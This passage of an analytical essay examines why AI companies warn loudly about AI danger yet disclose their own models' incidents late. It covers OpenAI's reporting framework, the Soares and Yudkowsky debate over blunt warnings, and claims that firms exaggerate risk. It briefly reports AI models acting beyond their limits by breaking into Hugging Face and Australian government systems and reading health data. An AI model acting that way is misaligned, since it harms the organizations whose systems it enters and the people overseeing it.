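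The company's stated reason was that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It gave a related explanation when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it often waited until it could put several cases into one report. An organization that treats incidents as research findings might well do this, but that doesn't explain why employees would have felt pressed to keep quiet.

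After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The two were unlikely to panic, though OpenAI may have expected them to make the answer public. Fear of new regulation is a simpler explanation for the refusal, since Casar has been pushing for stricter rules on AI companies.

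OpenAI's new framework lets any employee flag an incident for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases, including those where it may need to notify another organization. A breach like the one in Australia would probably count as complex, so the rule is weakest for the cases outsiders most need to know about. In practice, OpenAI seems to have become faster. It told the government of New South Wales about a different breach within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

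### Why the same companies are loud and late

The claim that AI may kill everyone is far more frightening than the news that a model read some health statistics. A company afraid of public panic should therefore hide the first and might as well admit the second. AI companies have mostly disclosed the first and hidden the second, which other motives explain better than fear of panic does.

| Motive | What a company would say about AI in general | What it would say about its own incidents |
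|---|---|---|
| Fear of panic | As little as possible | Little, especially about the most frightening |
| Legal liability | A lot in formal filings, where leaving out a risk can lead to lawsuits | As little as the law allows until lawyers have checked it |
| Investors | That its models are extremely powerful | Nothing embarrassing while it is raising money |
| Competition | That everyone needs rules, if rivals would find them harder to meet | Nothing that helps a rival win customers |
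| Security | Anything that doesn't help attackers | The main facts, once the weakness is closed |
| Real uncertainty | That experts disagree | Little until it knows what happened |

A general warning also spreads blame across the industry, while an incident report puts it on one company. Fear of blame, fear of liability and the wish to impress investors would each lead to both loud warnings and late disclosures. Security concerns explain why a company might keep a weakness from the public for a few weeks, but not why it would fail to tell the website's owner. Uncertainty explains some of the delay in Australia.

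The table can't show which motive mattered most, because several could lead to the same behaviour and one company can have all of them. The best evidence would be internal messages. Australia's parliament obtained its government's emails, but the messages OpenAI's managers sent each other between 12 August and 10 September are not public. When OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, it set the terms and limited their review to roughly a week of events. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access, so they may hesitate to press it on its motives.

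### Do worried people say less than they believe?

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks many people who fear AI understate their concerns when they talk about it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that this was a small worry compared with AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, which could start in as little as three years.

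If the guests feared the same thing, they softened their warning. Soares thinks such warnings fail for two reasons. Listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of a belief invites others to dismiss it. A mild proposal also makes a grave warning hard to believe. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Politicians assumed that anyone who really thought AI would kill everybody would ask for more than a yearly report, so they concluded that the bill was about something else, such as protecting big companies from smaller rivals.

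The legislature weakened the bill, and in 2024 the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it decided that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in an even milder form, while Soares decided that it had been too timid. He admits that the veto fits both views and so doesn't show which is right.

His better evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements but pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023, even though it worked in 2025.

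Seven people is a very small sample, and Soares reports the less encouraging results too. Few of the famous strangers they emailed replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. People who think a book is absurd usually ignore requests to comment on it. Praising a book also commits a person to much less than voting for a strict law. The response is decent evidence that serious people will listen to a blunt warning, which some of his colleagues had doubted, but weak evidence about what they will do next.

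Even if Soares is entirely right, his argument doesn't support the panic explanation. The people he criticises feared that listeners would underreact, by laughing at them or voting against them. He also mentions members of Congress who praised the book in private but would not endorse it. They may be softening their views in public, but their motive is more likely to be protecting their reputations than preventing panic.

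Some people who worry about AI have a reason to fear overreaction. If they convince a government that AI could decide who dominates the world, that government may race to build it first, which could increase the danger they are warning about. Soares quotes J. D. Vance, the US vice president, who had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about where rapid AI progress could lead. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares was encouraged anyway, because Vance was at least treating AI as more than an ordinary industry.

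### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Other critics think AI companies overstate the danger because it is good for business. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of extinction so that governments would pass laws that burden open-source competitors. Saying a product could destroy the world also implies that it is very powerful, which may attract customers and investors.

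The argument about competitors has some force because following rules costs a small company almost as much as a large one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a reporting law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford mandatory incident reporting, both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome it, though they may also sincerely want it.

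The timing of some warnings also fits the charge. Two days before it began to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Its leaders were talking at the time about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of a much weaker model, GPT-2, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the decision to withhold it a publicity stunt, but a company that was being careful with a new technology and changed course as evidence came in would have acted the same way.

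Several facts count against the view that people warn about AI mainly to promote it. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, nine years before he founded the AI company xAI. Former employees such as Coxon no longer have a product to promote. OpenAI withheld its newest model in September 2026 because of safety concerns. Giving up sales is better evidence of sincerity than publishing a blog post, though the company may also have feared lawsuits if another model attacked somebody.

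Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have argued for continued rapid development. Their example is only limited evidence that warnings about AI aren't commercially motivated, because companies have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who builds AI and would lose money if development slowed, whereas a company with a leading model might gain from rules that hold back its competitors. Huang's and Zuckerberg's optimism, like Amodei's alarm, could be self-interested or sincere.

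Soares and the critics could both be right about different statements. A company might exaggerate how powerful its next model will be and play down what its last one did. To show that it did either, we would need to know what its leaders believed, and for most of them we have only public statements. Those statements can also change a lot. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind about the danger, about regulation, or about what his company could say without harming itself.

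### Where the comparison with disasters fails

Nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe the way an engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to break. Astronomers could use the measured path of the asteroid 2024 YR4 to calculate its odds of impact, but estimates for AI rest on disputed guesses about machines that don't exist yet. In an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, some of the analysts interviewed thought a calamity was likely without adequate safeguards, while others called the idea vague and far-fetched.

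Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which makes a softened warning much harder to recognise. Suppose two ministers tell the public there is no cause for alarm. One thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and the other thinks it is one in ten. Only the second has softened anything, even though the two speeches are identical. Investigators can compare a speech about a dam with the engineers' report, but for a speech about AI they would need to know which experts the minister believed.

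People who hear that AI might kill everyone also can't evacuate, though they can vote or write to their representatives. This matters because frightening messages work best when they tell people what to do. So officials and developers can reasonably doubt the value of frightening people, even if they don't expect panic. But that doubt is a better reason to say what governments could do than to say nothing. The argument resembles Soares's complaint about bills that ask for too little.

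This difference mostly disappears when an AI model breaks into a particular organization's computers, because somebody can act. Services Australia took its portal offline within hours of confirming the weakness. Disclosures of such incidents are much more like disaster warnings than statements about extinction are, so the research on late warnings applies to them more directly. The incidents also resemble industrial accidents such as Three Mile Island, in which the company that caused the danger knows the most about it.

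Finally, people who want to say less about AI risk usually fear that lawmakers will ban or slow the technology, that investors will sell, or that another country will pull ahead. They rarely fear that crowds will panic. The reactions they fear could be excessive, and some could be self-fulfilling, like a bank run. But a senator who votes for a bad law after six months of hearings has not panicked in the sense used here, even if she was frightened. Evidence that people stay orderly in burning buildings doesn't show whether she will overreact, and an executive who expects her to overreact is not relying on the panic myth.
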